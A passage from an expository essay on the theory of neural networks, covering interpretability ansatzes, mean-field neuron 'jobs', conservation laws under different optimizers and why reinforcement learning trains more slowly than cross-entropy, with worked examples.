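WᵀW ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where the gradient is with respect to the input. Suppose the input coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the network has learned the product x₁x₂. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …), so the average on the right has 1 in its first two diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else. The first layer should therefore ignore every other coordinate.

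If the network has instead learned (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the gradient is (x₁, x₂, 0, …) and the average is the same. The ansatz identifies which inputs the network uses, but finding out what the network does with them requires looking inside it. The ansatz is also inexact, and theorists have only partly explained why it holds.

Dmitry and Lauren see a larger role for theory. They argue that every interpretation compares a real network with an idealized model, so theorists can help by supplying good models. Their main example is work by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel on modular addition in Bayesian two-layer networks. The theory gives the whole distribution of the trained weights, including the Fourier features, and predicts how much data the network needs before it switches from memorizing to generalizing. Its predictions closely matched experiments with wide finite networks. Dmitry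 and Lauren think researchers could have found the network's algorithm this way even if nobody had reverse-engineered a trained network.

This is a good answer to the claim that theory can't determine which features a network learns, but only for a task whose structure is fully known. Nobody can describe the structure of natural text that precisely.

Vaintrob proposes a picture of mean-field networks that might extend to more complicated tasks. In this picture, each neuron has one of a limited number of "jobs", and the weight between two neurons is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on their jobs. The number of possible jobs depends on the training data, not on the network's width. For a network that has learned a logic circuit, the jobs could correspond to the circuit's gates. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and five equally common jobs, about 2,000 interchangeable neurons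 do each job, and interpretability researchers could study the five jobs instead of the individual neurons.

A large model might run many such circuits in parallel. Vaintrob expects them to compete for limited resources, such as the total size of the weights, so each would face more pressure to stay simple than it would alone. This is still a conjecture, and Vaintrob doesn't expect it to become a complete theory of interpretability, partly because some neurons specialize.

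LawrenceC and Vaintrob also disagreed about how advanced the field is. Vaintrob compared it to physics before the standard model, when physicists had useful tools that each explained only a small part of what they observed. LawrenceC replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. LawrenceC compared scaling laws to the statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, but argued that the theory of networks has only rudimentary counterparts to those discoveries about the sun.

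### Future architectures, optimizers and training methods

A theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet, whereas researchers have to retest a measured regularity when the technology changes.

New architectures are probably the smallest problem for the kernel theorems, since Tensor Programs should cover most of them. But the theorems describe what happens as layers become wider, and current models can also grow by having more attention heads, a longer context, or, in mixture-of-experts models, more subnetworks called experts. A model that grows by adding experts of fixed size never approaches the limit in which each expert is infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues note that the result can depend on the order in which quantities go to infinity, and that theorists still have to work out how the limits interact in such models.

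A new optimizer can change the scaling rules. With a batch 16 times larger, stochastic gradient descent needs a learning rate about 16 times higher to follow nearly the same path, while adaptive methods such as Adam need only about a fourfold increase.

The optimizer also determines which quantities stay constant during training. In the model f(x) = abx, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Continuous gradient descent gives

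da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2gab, and a² − b² stays constant. This holds for any data and any differentiable loss, because the derivation assumes only that a and b enter the model as a product. But an optimizer that moves all weights by equal amounts, as Adam roughly does at times, keeps a − b constant instead, as long as both weights are positive. If a = 3 and b = 1 at the start and the product has to reach 12, gradient descent ends near a = 4.08 and b = 2.94, and the other optimizer ends near a = 4.61 and b = 2.61. Simon and colleagues describe similar conservation laws for nonlinear networks, but they consider it an open question why adaptive optimizers work better than plain gradient descent for language models.

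Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, violates a more basic assumption of the main theorems about training, which is that the data, or the distribution they come from, are fixed in advance. The model produces much of its own training data, so the data change as its weights change.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is adjustable and p starts at 0.001. If engineers train it on the correct answer with cross-entropy, s grows at the rate 1 − p. If it instead samples its own answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one, the average reward is p, and following the gradient of that average makes s grow at the rate p(1 − p). The extra factor p appears because the model gets a reward only when it answers correctly. Reaching p = 0.5 takes about 8 units of time with the first method and about 1,013 with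 the second, or about 130 times as long. Much later, the probability of a wrong answer falls as 1/t under both methods, so they share an exponent despite the difference in training time.

Simon and colleagues ask whether solvable models of nonlinear networks could be useful for reinforcement learning, and leave the question open. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear in the weights. If fine-tuning by reinforcement learning is too, kernel theory might describe short stretches of it, but researchers would have to measure the pretrained model's kernel.

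Simon and colleagues write that a precise account of what different models' learned representations share would give theorists confidence that results about one model apply to many others. They add that nobody knows the full range of settings in which representations converge. If shared data are the main cause of convergence, models with new architectures should still converge when they train on the same text. There would be less reason to expect convergence among models that learn mostly from their own attempts at different tasks.
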